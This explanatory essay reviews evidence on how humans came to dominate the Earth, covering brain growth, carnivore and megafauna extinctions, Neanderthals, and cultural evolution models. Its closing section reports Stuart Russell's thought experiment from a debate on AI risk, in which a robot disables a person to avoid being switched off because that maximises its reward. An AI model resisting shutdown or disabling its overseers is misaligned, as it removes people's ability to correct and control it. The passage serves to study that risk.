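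| When | What happened | People alive | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million to 300,000 years ago | Brains roughly tripled in size | Unknown | Brains and tools |
| About 300,000 years ago | First fossils resembling *Homo sapiens* | Effective size of 15,000 to 18,000 | Brain size reached today's range |
| From about 70,000 years ago | People in Africa used more forest and desert | Unknown | Habitats, and probably contacts between groups |
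| About 50,000 to 16,000 years ago | People settled Australia, northern Eurasia and the Americas | Perhaps a few million by the end | Tools and local knowledge |
| About 12,000 years ago | Farming began | 4 million, or up to 20 million | Food supply |
| AD 1 | Farming was widespread | 190 million | Food supply, cities and states |
| 1804 | Industry was spreading | 1 billion | Energy from coal |
| 2022 | | 8 billion | Energy, medicine and fertiliser |

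### Early hominins and East Africa's carnivores

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. As their brains evolved to be larger, East Africa lost most of its large carnivores, including sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the two trends were connected, using 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years.

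The team compared models in which the extinction rate depended on temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover or average hominin brain size. Among carnivores heavier than 21 kilograms, extinctions became much more frequent, and the rate followed brain size and forest cover far better than temperature or rainfall. Smaller carnivores died out at a steady rate. This pattern fits competition with hominins, because large carnivores depend on a few big kills, and a rival can steal the carcass or hunt the prey first.

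Hominin brain size and forest cover changed almost in step (R² = 0.87), so the fossils alone can't separate their effects. Faurby and colleagues therefore used data from Africa today to estimate that the past changes in climate and forest should have had almost no effect on the share of carnivores that are large. They also looked at North America, which had no hominins for most of this period. Forests shrank there too, yet the share of large carnivores rose slightly, from 34–37% to 42–43%.

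These comparisons make forest loss a less likely cause, but they don't show that intelligence caused the extinctions. Hominins were making stone tools by about 3.3 million years ago and could probably run long distances by about 2 million years ago. Their population may also have grown. Anything that increased steadily over the period would fit the extinctions about as well as brain size does, and the study did not test tools or population as separate predictors.

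In the best model, the effect also starts four million years ago, before any known stone tools, when hominin brains were not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Faurby and colleagues suggest that early hominins stole carcasses, perhaps driving predators away with thorny branches. This is possible, but there is little direct evidence of it from that time.

### Wider habitats from 70,000 years ago

The earliest fossils resembling *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. These people had brains within today's size range, but their skulls were longer and lower than ours. The rounder modern shape developed gradually and was not complete until between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the brain's organisation may have changed after its size did.

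*Homo sapiens* left Africa several times without lasting success. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* lists evidence of the species in Europe about 210,000 years ago, in south-western Asia about 177,000 years ago and in China 100,000 to 80,000 years ago. These groups left little or no trace in the DNA of living people. Most of the ancestry of people outside Africa comes from a later expansion that began about 50,000 years ago.

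*Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) examines what changed before humans spread out of Africa. The team matched 479 dated layers at African archaeological sites to simulations of the climate and vegetation at the time, then compared two statistical models. In one, people always tolerated the same conditions, so their range could change only when the climate did. In the other, their tolerance could change too. Because recent sites survive better than old ones, the team drew 100 random samples with the layers spread evenly over time. The model with changing tolerance was clearly better in 91 of them.

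From about 70,000 years ago, people made more use of deserts and the forests of West and Central Africa. A second expansion began about 29,000 years ago and eventually reached every region of the continent. Hallett and colleagues do not attribute this spread to a single invention or a sudden rise in intelligence, since complex weapons and signs of symbolic behaviour had appeared much earlier. They add that a wider range does not necessarily mean a larger population, because deserts support few people.

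Andrea Manica, a geneticist on the team, described the change to The New York Times (2025) as "a more connected species". As people moved into the deserts and forests that had separated them, they met more often and exchanged more ideas. A drier climate may have pushed them there by shrinking the habitats they preferred.

Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by combining genomes, archaeological sites and climate in a simulation. In it, groups across Africa become widely connected 70,000 to 65,000 years ago, for the first time since about 200,000 years ago. New and more complex stone toolkits appeared in southern Africa around then, and some archaeologists had attributed them to better brains. Contact between groups could explain the toolkits instead, but the connections are inferred, and Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues warn that a match in timing doesn't prove a cause.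 Their study also isn't independent support for Hallett's, since the two share several authors and it uses an expanded version of the same site data.

### Why did Neanderthals disappear?

Neanderthals are the best test of whether a large brain is enough to make a species dominant. They lived in Europe and western Asia, and their brains were on average at least as large as ours, though their bodies were heavier. *Homo sapiens* was in southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, and Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago.

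Neanderthals may have died out because there were too few of them. In *Hypothesis* (2026), the geneticist David Reich cites estimates that their lineage was on average two to seven times smaller than that of modern humans. Small populations are more vulnerable to inbreeding and bad luck. They can also lose out to a group that can live more densely on the same land.

Reich's paper includes a simulation of such a contest. It represents an earlier event, a proposed spread of relatives of modern humans into Europe 400,000 to 250,000 years ago, but the arithmetic applies to any two groups that need the same resources. Suppose a valley can support 20 people of group A or 40 of group B, and 15 of each live there. With Reich's growth rate of 0.5 per generation, the expected numbers in the next generation are:

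group A = 15 × (1 + 0.5 × (20 − 30) / 30) = 12.5

group B = 15 × (1 + 0.5 × (40 − 30) / 30) = 17.5

In the model, group A shrinks until it disappears, even if nobody fights. The model assumes that group B can live more densely but doesn't include the reason, which could be better tools, closer cooperation or greater intelligence.

Social networks could be part of the reason. *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe* cites genetic evidence that Neanderthals lived in smaller groups than recent hunter-gatherers. According to *Human societal development*, people in the Old Stone Age lived in bands of about 25 to 40 and often moved between bands of the same tribe. Ties between bands can help people survive a bad season and preserve a skill when the only local expert dies. But archaeologists can't observe Neanderthal networks directly, so this is an inference.

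*Homo sapiens* may also have had better throwing weapons and warmer clothes, but the gap in technology was not always large. Reich points out that Neanderthals and early modern humans in Africa both used the Levallois technique, in which a toolmaker shapes a stone before striking a flake of the desired form from it. Sudden climate swings may have hurt Neanderthals, but they had survived earlier cold periods, so climate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

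Some Neanderthals joined *Homo sapiens* groups or had children with them. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals* argued against interbreeding, but later work on ancient DNA proved that it happened. Most people outside Africa have roughly 2% Neanderthal ancestry. Neanderthals could therefore have disappeared partly because they were absorbed into a larger population.

Researchers broadly agree that Neanderthals were few, overlapped and interbred with *Homo sapiens*, and then disappeared as a separate population. They still disagree about how much each cause contributed to the disappearance. A difference in mental ability may also have played a part, because skulls of equal size don't guarantee equal abilities. Neanderthals do show that a large brain doesn't ensure success, as do the *Homo sapiens* who reached Europe about 210,000 years ago and died out there while Neanderthals survived.

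### The loss of the largest mammals

As *Homo sapiens* spread, most of the world's largest land animals died out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing at least a tonne survived. Australia lost every land species over 50 kilograms, mostly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Extinctions in the Americas began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. New Zealand's giant flightless birds died out about 600 years ago, soon after people arrived.

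Svenning and colleagues argue that humans were the main cause of the extinctions. Earlier ice ages were just as severe, but large animals did not die out disproportionately during them. Losses were lightest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside hominins the longest, and heaviest where people were new. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, found a similar pattern in surviving species. The genomes of 139 large mammals show that more than 90% had declined sharply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and human expansion explains these declines better than climate does. Svenning co-wrote both papers, so they do not come from separate teams.

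The main dispute is about whether hunting or climate caused the extinctions of large animals in North America. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) estimated changes in animal and human populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. It linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for uncertainty in each date. It found that between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, large animals declined when the climate cooled, and their numbers showed no relationship with human numbers.

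That result is evidence against the idea that a fast-growing human population quickly wiped out the animals. It is weaker evidence against hunting in general, because a small and stable number of hunters can exterminate a slow-breeding species. If a herd can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters take 5%, it shrinks by 2% a year, halving about every 34 years and falling to a thousandth of its size in about 340. Critics also objected that dated remains are too unreliable for estimating population in this period, and Stewart and colleagues' *Reply to* (2022) defended the analysis.

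Direct evidence of hunting is patchy. Svenning and colleagues list kill sites in Africa, Eurasia and both Americas, but none in Australia or New Guinea. Earlier researchers took a cut leg bone from an extinct Australian kangaroo as a sign of butchery. *Australia's First Peoples* has since re-examined the bone, and the cut was probably made after it had dried out or fossilised.

The worldwide pattern of extinctions makes humans the most likely main cause, but the role of climate in particular regions is still unsettled. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, notes that even if climate change contributed, humans would still have been decisive if the animals could have survived it without human pressure.

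Earlier hominins also hunted large animals but did not cause losses on this scale. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to the denser populations and more advanced culture of *Homo sapiens*. If that is right, large-brained hunters became much more destructive without their brains getting any bigger.

### Farming and industry

Hunter-gatherers were very thinly spread. *Approaching prehistoric demography* (Schmidt, Hilpert and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about 1,600 people lived across 2.3 million square kilometres of Europe between 42,000 and 33,000 years ago, or 0.0007 per square kilometre. Other methods give far higher figures. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* estimates that Europe's climate 21,000 years ago could have supported about 117,500 people (range 28,300 to 625,000) if they had filled all the available land.

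Farming raised the carrying capacity, because a field of wheat feeds more people than the same area of wild plants and game. Schmidt and colleagues estimate about 0.6 people per square kilometre for early farmers around 5100 BC, more than 20 times their estimate for even the areas that earlier hunter-gatherers used most.

Industry then added a new source of energy. A person gets about 100 watts from food, but people now use an average of more than 2,000 watts each from fuel and electricity. Machines, fertiliser and better transport increased the food supply, while clean water and vaccines kept more children alive. Based on the totals in the table, the population doubled about every 1,800 years between the start of farming and AD 1, every 750 years from AD 1 to 1804, and every 73 years from 1804 to 2022.

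### Can intelligence explain the timing?

Brain size has changed little in 300,000 years, yet almost all human population growth happened in the last 12,000. Even if the brain's organisation kept changing until 35,000 years ago, that was still more than 20,000 years before farming and nearly 35,000 before industry. Differences in individual intelligence therefore can't by themselves explain why the largest population increases happened when they did.

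The best reply is that intelligence was necessary but its effects took a long time to build up. Slow growth can look like no growth for a very long time. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites an estimate that the population grew by 0.001% to 0.003% a year before farming. At 0.002%, 16,000 people would become about 5 million in 290,000 years:

16,000 × e^(0.00002 × 290,000) ≈ 5.3 million

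This is only an illustration, because real populations rose and fell. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) shows that archaeological data are too coarse to detect those changes. But the illustration shows that a constant ability could have produced several million people without any late improvement in the brain.

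It doesn't explain why growth then sped up, to about 0.04% a year between the start of farming and AD 1 and nearly 1% since 1804. Something else had to increase, and cumulative culture is an obvious candidate. Intelligence may make cumulative culture possible.

The history of farming supports this reply. People in the Americas and Eurasia took up farming independently, after thousands of years apart. The two populations are unlikely to have separately evolved the necessary intelligence at about the same time, so their common ancestors probably had it already. The warmer, more stable climate after the last ice age made farming easier, but there is no known farming from an earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago. Accumulated knowledge, larger populations and wider contacts most likely explain why farming appeared only in the later period, although a late change in the organisation of the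 brain remains possible.

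## Did intelligence, culture or cooperation make humans dominant?

Human numbers kept rising long after human brains had stopped growing, so intelligence alone can't explain when people became dominant. It might still explain why humans, rather than chimpanzees, became dominant. Researchers usually emphasize one of three human abilities: reasoning out how the world works, inheriting more knowledge than anyone could discover alone, and cooperating in large groups with people who are not relatives. Hardly anyone thinks only one of these mattered, but researchers disagree about which mattered most and which had to come first.

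### The case for reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the best-known case for intelligence in *The cognitive niche* (2010), which develops an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Over many generations, prey therefore evolve speed or armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. People can invent traps and ways of cooking out poisons much faster than prey and plants can evolve new defences. Because this advantage comes from reasoning about cause and effect, it applies in any habitat.

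Pinker's main example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters smoked the burrow, sealed its other exits and put their ears to the ground, but the holes they dug kept missing the tunnel. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the knot was. He laid the same length of vine along the ground to mark the direction, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt.

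This account is particularly good at explaining control over other species, because it covers how people overcome a specific animal, not only how they spread. But Pinker acknowledges that the hunters learned some of their methods from earlier generations and improvised the rest. He also cites evidence that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32. This suggests that hunting depends on knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge each hunter worked out for himself.

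Superior reasoning may not be the whole difference between humans and apes, because young children do only about as well as chimpanzees at problems with objects. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right on problems of space, quantity and cause, and the orangutans got 59%. On social problems, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution, the children got about 74% right and the apes got about a third right.

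Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which then help them develop other cognitive skills. Their comparison of toddlers with apes has two weaknesses. Humans ran the tests, so the apes had to read the signals of another species. Toddlers are also still developing mentally, so their results can't show that human adults reason no better than apes. The results do show that a large human advantage in social learning appears before any comparable advantage in handling objects.

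### The case for inherited knowledge

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson argue that people occupy a "cultural niche". In their view, techniques for living in the Arctic or the desert are too complex for anyone to work out in a lifetime. People copy what successful neighbours do, often without knowing why it works, and small improvements accumulate over generations.

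Researchers who credit culture for human dominance point to European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where local people lived well. In 1846 ice trapped John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The 105 men still alive in 1848 set out on foot, and all died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for generations by hunting seals at their breathing holes, building snow houses and sewing clothes from caribou skin. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island half a century later, he learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel.

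Franklin's men are an imperfect test, because many were probably ill and 105 people would have struggled to feed themselves in a place where the Netsilik lived in small, scattered groups. The Burke and Wills expedition is a better test. In 1861 three of its members were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert, where the Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later gathered nardoo themselves and ate plenty of it, but kept getting weaker. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they probably didn't prepare it as the Yandruwandha did. Burke and Wills died, but the third man, John King, went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

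In these stories, brainpower is roughly constant and only local knowledge differs, so they are good evidence that intelligence alone is not enough. But Boyd and colleagues chose well-known disasters, and the stories don't show how the Inuit or the Yandruwandha first acquired their knowledge. Their ancestors may have worked out much of it by reasoning.

Cassava, or manioc, is a tropical root crop that shows why reasoning might not get people all the way. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to kill. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, put rough figures on four ways of preparing it. Peeling removes 50% of the cyanide, soaking removes 31% of what is left, and boiling removes 45% of what is left after that. Grating removes nothing by itself, but they assume that it raises the effect of soaking to 41%. With all four steps, the share of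 cyanide remaining is

0.50 × 0.59 × 0.55 ≈ 16%

Without grating, it is about 19%. A cook who tried grating before anyone had thought of soaking would see no benefit and might well give up grating. A community could discover the four steps in 24 different orders, but each new step brings an improvement only in the 12 orders where soaking comes before grating.

Taste is not a reliable guide to safety either. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* takes up Henrich's point that cyanide at levels too low to taste does serious harm over the years. Someone who dropped a tedious step because the food tasted fine would be reasoning sensibly but would slowly poison their family, so it is safer to copy the whole routine on trust.

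### Improvement without understanding

Maxime Derex, Boyd and colleagues tried to produce this kind of improvement in a laboratory. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* describes the 2019 experiment. Participants repositioned a weight on each of a wheel's four spokes to make the wheel roll down a ramp as fast as possible. Weights near the hub make the wheel faster, because less energy goes into spinning it, and setting the weights slightly off balance can give it a quicker start.

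The team arranged people in 14 chains of five. The first person in each chain had a few tries, and each later person saw the previous person's settings before trying their own. By the end of the chains, the wheels were rolling almost as fast as the apparatus allowed. Each participant also had to say which of two wheels would be faster. The first people in the chains did only slightly better than guessing, and the fifth people did no better than the first.

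In another version, people could pass on a written explanation of their settings, but understanding still did not improve. Most of the explanations were wrong or incomplete, and according to Derex they stopped people from trying settings that would have worked better.

In 2021 the psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did improve along the chains, contrary to the original result. A wheel with four weights is much simpler than a kayak, and people can see at once how fast it rolls, so they can improve it by keeping whichever design rolls fastest. The original experiment shows at most that a design can improve without better understanding, not that most human technology developed that way. Boyd himself told ASU News that intelligence is important for human adaptation but "not enough".

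Evidence from real societies also favours cultural inheritance. If people mostly worked out how to live from their surroundings, groups in similar environments should behave alike whatever their ancestry. In a study described by the Santa Fe Institute, Charles Perreault and Sarah Mathew tested this prediction using data on 172 Native American societies at the time of European contact. Cultural history usually explained more of the differences in behaviour than the environment did. But some of those inherited differences may have had no practical effect, so the study can't show how much each custom helped people survive.

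### The case for cooperation

Some inventions, such as driving a herd of horses over a cliff, work only if people cooperate. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker points out that humans trade, hunt and raise children with people who are not their relatives, a kind of cooperation that does not evolve easily. Ant workers cooperate on a huge scale, but mostly with their own family. In 2011 the anthropologist Kim Hill and colleagues studied 32 present-day foraging societies and found that parents, children and siblings generally make up less than a tenth of a person's band. Chimpanzees live in communities that rarely exceed 150, and males from neighbouring communities sometimes kill one another.

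A little arithmetic shows why cooperation among non-relatives tends to break down. Suppose 20 people can each spend a day building a fish trap, and each day of work yields food worth three days, which all 20 share equally. If everyone works, each person gains

3 − 1 = 2

If one person stays at home while the other 19 work, that person gains

19 × 3 / 20 = 2.85

Each person is better off staying at home whatever the others do, so the trap may never be built, although all 20 would benefit from it. A fine worth more than 0.85 of a day would make working the better choice.

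Two partners can each punish the other by refusing to help next time, but in a group of 20, refusing to help also hurts the 18 members who did nothing wrong. Large groups therefore need rules about who owes what, and people willing to enforce them. Among the Turkana, herders in Kenya who have no central government, several hundred men from different settlements may join a cattle raid. Mathew and Boyd reported in 2011 that many of the raiders are neither relatives nor close acquaintances, and that the community fines or beats men who desert.

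This is a strong case for cooperation as a source of control. Large-scale farming, armies and whaling fleets all require strangers to work together, and so does an agreement to stop whaling. But people learn the rules they cooperate by. Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, treats the social norms that sustain large-scale cooperation as products of culture, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *How humans’ capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread* (2026). Such cooperation also requires mental abilities. Pinker lists recognising individuals, remembering what they did and judging whether they broke an agreement.

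### How fast humans spread

Perreault's study tries to measure how much culture contributed to the size of the human range. Humans occupy about 51 million square miles (132 million square kilometres), according to ASU News' *How humans took over the planet*. That is nearly nine tenths of the Earth's land. Perreault compared the human range with range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal, grouped into genera, families and orders. He then worked out how the size of a group's range varies with its age, number of species and variety of body sizes.

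Those relationships give a rough idea of how much evolution mammals usually need to cover an area as large as the human range. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* reports the answer as 88 million years and about 2,200 species. *Homo sapiens* took about 300,000 years and remained one species:

88,000,000 / 300,000 ≈ 293

The exact ratio depends on the starting date. Counting from the main expansion out of Africa, about 50,000 years ago, would make it about 1,760. The ratio also depends on treating humans as an average mammal. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* supports the basic pattern, since older species had larger ranges in nearly every group it covered, but there are large exceptions. The grey wolf is a single species far younger than 88 million years, yet it is the most widespread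 wild mammal. Humans cover far more land than a typical mammal does, but only about twice as much as the wolf.

Perreault argues that humans are generalists as a species, but that each society specialises in its own environment. An Inuit hunter and a Kalahari hunter would each struggle in the other's home, although they differ little genetically. Other mammals usually have to split into separate species to specialise so closely.

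The speed of cultural change could account for this. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared rates of change in human technologies with rates of change in animals' bodies. Change looks faster when measured over short periods, and records of technology often cover shorter periods than fossils do. Culture still changed faster after Perreault corrected for this and for differences in generation length.

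However, the 88 million years is an estimate of how long genetic evolution would have needed, and it doesn't measure the effect of culture. Alex Mesoudi, a psychologist who worked on the wheel experiment, told Scientific American that the cause could instead be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination. These explanations are hard to separate using range maps, because humans differ from wolves in all of these traits at once.

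### Skill and population size

Henrich's 2004 model shows how the number of people could affect what a society knows. Suppose *N* people all try to copy the most skilled person among them. Most copies fall short of the original by about *a*, which represents how hard the skill is to learn, and *b* represents how much the results vary. Occasionally a learner does better than the teacher, by luck or insight.

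In a larger population, the best person is likely to be further above the average. With the distribution Henrich used, the gap is b × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls short of that best person by a − 0.577b. Subtracting this loss from the gap gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

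N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

If a/b is 7, this is about 616 people. If a/b is 9, because the skill is harder to copy or learners vary less, it is about 4,550. Smaller populations gradually lose the skill and larger ones improve it:

| People sharing the skill | Change per generation if a/b = 7 | Change per generation if a/b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8b | −3.8b |
| 616 | 0 | −2b |
| 4,550 | +2b | 0 |

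Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland, and they no longer made the bone tools their ancestors had made. In the model, 4,000 people would slowly lose a skill with an a/b of 9, even with minds no different from anyone else's.

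In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists criticised both the model and the evidence for it. Hunter-gatherers often learn from their parents and other close relatives, whereas in Henrich's model every learner copies the most skilled person in the population. Among recent hunter-gatherers, the variety of tools seems to depend more on climate and the risk of going hungry than on population size. Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

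Other data support Henrich. In 2010 the anthropologist Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten island societies in the Pacific and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But ten societies are a small sample, and archaeologists can rarely count how many people learn from one another, which is the number that matters. The formula is best treated as an argument that population size can matter, not as a way to calculate how many people a given tool requires.

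*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) adds the reverse effect, in which skill raises the number of people the land can support. In its main example, an area supports 50 people if it has more than 13 skilled people and 20 otherwise, and half of any population becomes skilled. A population of 20 has only 10 skilled people, so it stays at 20. If migration brings it to 30, it has 15 skilled people and grows towards 50. The same people on the same land can therefore remain at either population size.

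In Kumata and colleagues' model, modern humans spread in two waves into land already occupied by an earlier human group. The first wave has a low density and lives alongside the residents. The second is dense and skilled, and replaces them. A narrow corridor, such as a strip of land between two seas, barely affects the first wave but can delay or stop the second, because skilled people leaving the corridor spread over a wide area and their density can fall below the level needed for their numbers to keep growing.

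In the main model, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* have the same birth rate, mobility and ability to learn. The newcomers, *Homo sapiens*, win because they start with a dense, skilled population. The model shows that one group can replace another without any difference in individual ability. It doesn't show that Neanderthals were as intelligent as *Homo sapiens*, because it assumes equality instead of testing it.

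It is unclear whether more people led to better skills or the other way round. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes both possibilities for the burst of new culture in the later Old Stone Age. Migration could have brought ideas together and so raised the population, or an invention could have raised the population first and caused the migration.

### Culture in other animals

Many animals learn from one another. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (Whitehead, Laland and colleagues, 2019) describes how British tits in the 1940s learned to pierce milk bottles and drink the cream. The habit spread too fast for each bird to have discovered it alone. But the birds did not build on it, and until recently most researchers thought only humans had cumulative culture.

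Two experiments from 2024 cast doubt on part of that view. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None solved it in three months. The team then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 of the others learned the technique.

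Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Bees left with the box for days never opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step, but a third of the bees that later watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward.

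In both experiments, animals learned a technique that they had failed to invent. People devised the original solutions, and neither experiment showed the technique improving as it passed from one animal to the next. Still, the bumblebee result casts doubt on the idea that such learning needs a large brain. Whitehead and colleagues explain that much social learning relies on simple associations between an action or a cue and a reward, which many kinds of animals can form.

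Wild chimpanzees provide better evidence of improvement. Also in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the foraging techniques of chimpanzee populations across Africa with genetic signs of recent migration between them. Techniques that use several tools in sequence, such as digging into a termite nest with a stout stick and then fishing with a thin stem, tended to occur in populations linked by migration. The team suggests that females, who usually leave home when they mature, carried simple techniques to new groups, where others built on them. Nobody saw this happen, so it is an inference from the pattern. If the inference is right, chimpanzees have the beginnings of cumulative culture, and limited contact between groups helps to explain why that culture has not developed further.

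### How the three causes depend on each other

Pinker argues that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. A useful technique is worth more to someone who can explain it, who can then trade the explanation with a partner. Grammar greatly increases what people can explain. With about ten choices for each word, a speaker can produce 10²⁰ different sentences of 20 words. Pinker usually represents the intelligence side of this debate, but his theory includes much of the other side's argument. The two sides still disagree mainly about how well people understand the techniques they pass on.

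Fogarty and Hoyle give an example of intelligence, culture and cooperation working together. In their model, a population splits a technology into parts, different groups improve each part, and they combine the results. One group changing a 12-part tool one part at a time needs 12 steps, while three groups working on four parts each at the same time need only four. Dividing the problem sensibly takes reasoning, sharing the results takes cooperation, and keeping them takes culture. The method can fail when the parts affect one another, as grating and soaking do, because the best versions of each part may not work best together.

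Tools and anatomy also influenced each other, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026). People with a stronger grip use stone flakes more efficiently, so toolmaking may have favoured stronger hands, which then allowed more demanding tools. Cutting up food also reduced the need for large teeth. Key notes that it is often impossible to tell whether the tool or the anatomical change came first. For example, a bony projection that steadies the middle of the hand appears in a fossil 1.42 million years old, and large hand-axes appear about 1.75 million years ago. The projection may have made the axes possible, or it may have evolved because hominins were using them.

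Brains may have grown through a similar loop. Whitehead and colleagues report that, across 184 primate species, those with larger brains show more evidence of social learning. Sumatran orangutans have more known traditions, slightly larger brains and better results on mental tests than Bornean orangutans. So part of the human brain's growth could be a result of culture rather than its original cause. This need not happen in every social animal. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that living in a group can also reduce the need for intelligence, since companions make the world less uncertain.

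*The origins of human cumulative culture* treats cooperation as the most important factor. It proposes that foraging made early humans depend more on one another, and that networks linking many bands then sped up cultural and genetic change. This fits the chimpanzee evidence and the spread of contacts in Africa about 70,000 years ago. Ability still matters, because contact between bands is useful only if people can learn what the other band knows.

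### Could a small gain have been enough?

If these causes reinforce one another, a small gain in individual ability might have had enormous effects. In Henrich's formula, a population of 1,000 people in contact maintains its level of skill when a/b is about 7.5. Skill falls by 0.12b per generation at 7.6 and rises by 0.08b at 7.4, so a difference of less than 3% in how well people learn can determine whether a society's skill declines or improves.

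The formula makes this look too easy because it keeps *a* the same however advanced the skill becomes. In practice, a kayak is harder to copy than a raft, so slightly better learners would improve their tools for a while and then stop at a slightly higher level. Progress would continue only if the better tools also supported more people, as they do in the model by Kumata and colleagues. In that model, a population of 20 could escape its low level if the share who become skilled rose from 50% to 66%, because it would then have 13.2 skilled people, just above the threshold of 13. That is a substantial gain, but it eventually supports a population two and a half times as large.

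*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* argues that a mind like a chimpanzee's would have needed only small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention to rely more on learning from others. Tolerance matters because a young ape can't learn much from an adult that chases it away, but it is not a form of intelligence.

A single late mutation is a less plausible explanation. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* objects to the idea that one gene for creativity set off the growth of culture about 50,000 years ago, because Neanderthal culture seems to have sped up at about the same time. It suggests that rapid climate swings favored any large-brained human with a flexible culture.

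The tripling of hominin brain size over several million years could have begun with a slight improvement in learning, if that improvement made culture more useful and culture then favoured larger brains. Nobody can test this directly, because it happened once and left few traces of how hominins learned. The models show that a small gain could have been enough, but only in an animal that already had free hands, a long childhood and companions worth copying. Octopuses mostly live alone, so one that became a slightly better learner would still have almost no others to learn from.

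## Did natural selection make humans seek to expand?

Reasoning, culture and cooperation help explain how people were able to take over so much of the Earth, but not why they wanted to. One answer is that natural selection gave people an urge to survive, breed and get ahead of rivals, and that intelligence only helped them act on it. If so, an intelligent mind with a different origin would have no such urge.

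### The argument from orangutans and elephants

In "Don't Fear the Terminator," a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which are useful to an animal but don't make it want to dominate others. They suggest that people connect intelligence with dominance because humans descend from often violent primates among whom clever individuals gained rank and had more young.

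Zador and LeCun conclude that the wish to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, but males of both species fight over females. If humans had evolved from orangutans or elephants, the connection between intelligence and dominance might seem less natural. AI never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun think it has no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give it.

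In 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on social media that humans would still be the "apex species" after AI became more intelligent, because the apex species is the one that sets the agenda. He argued that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate because they evolved in ranked groups, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, have no such drive. He compared AI to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than the politician but mostly don't want the job.

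The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without any drive for it, because power helps with almost any task. Russell gave a minimal example in an online debate with Zador and LeCun in 2019. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no other reward. There is a probability *q* that a person will switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person first. Its expected reward is

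1 − q if it leaves the person alone

1 if it presses the button

Pressing the button is better whenever *q* is above zero, even though the robot has no fear of death and no wish to rule.

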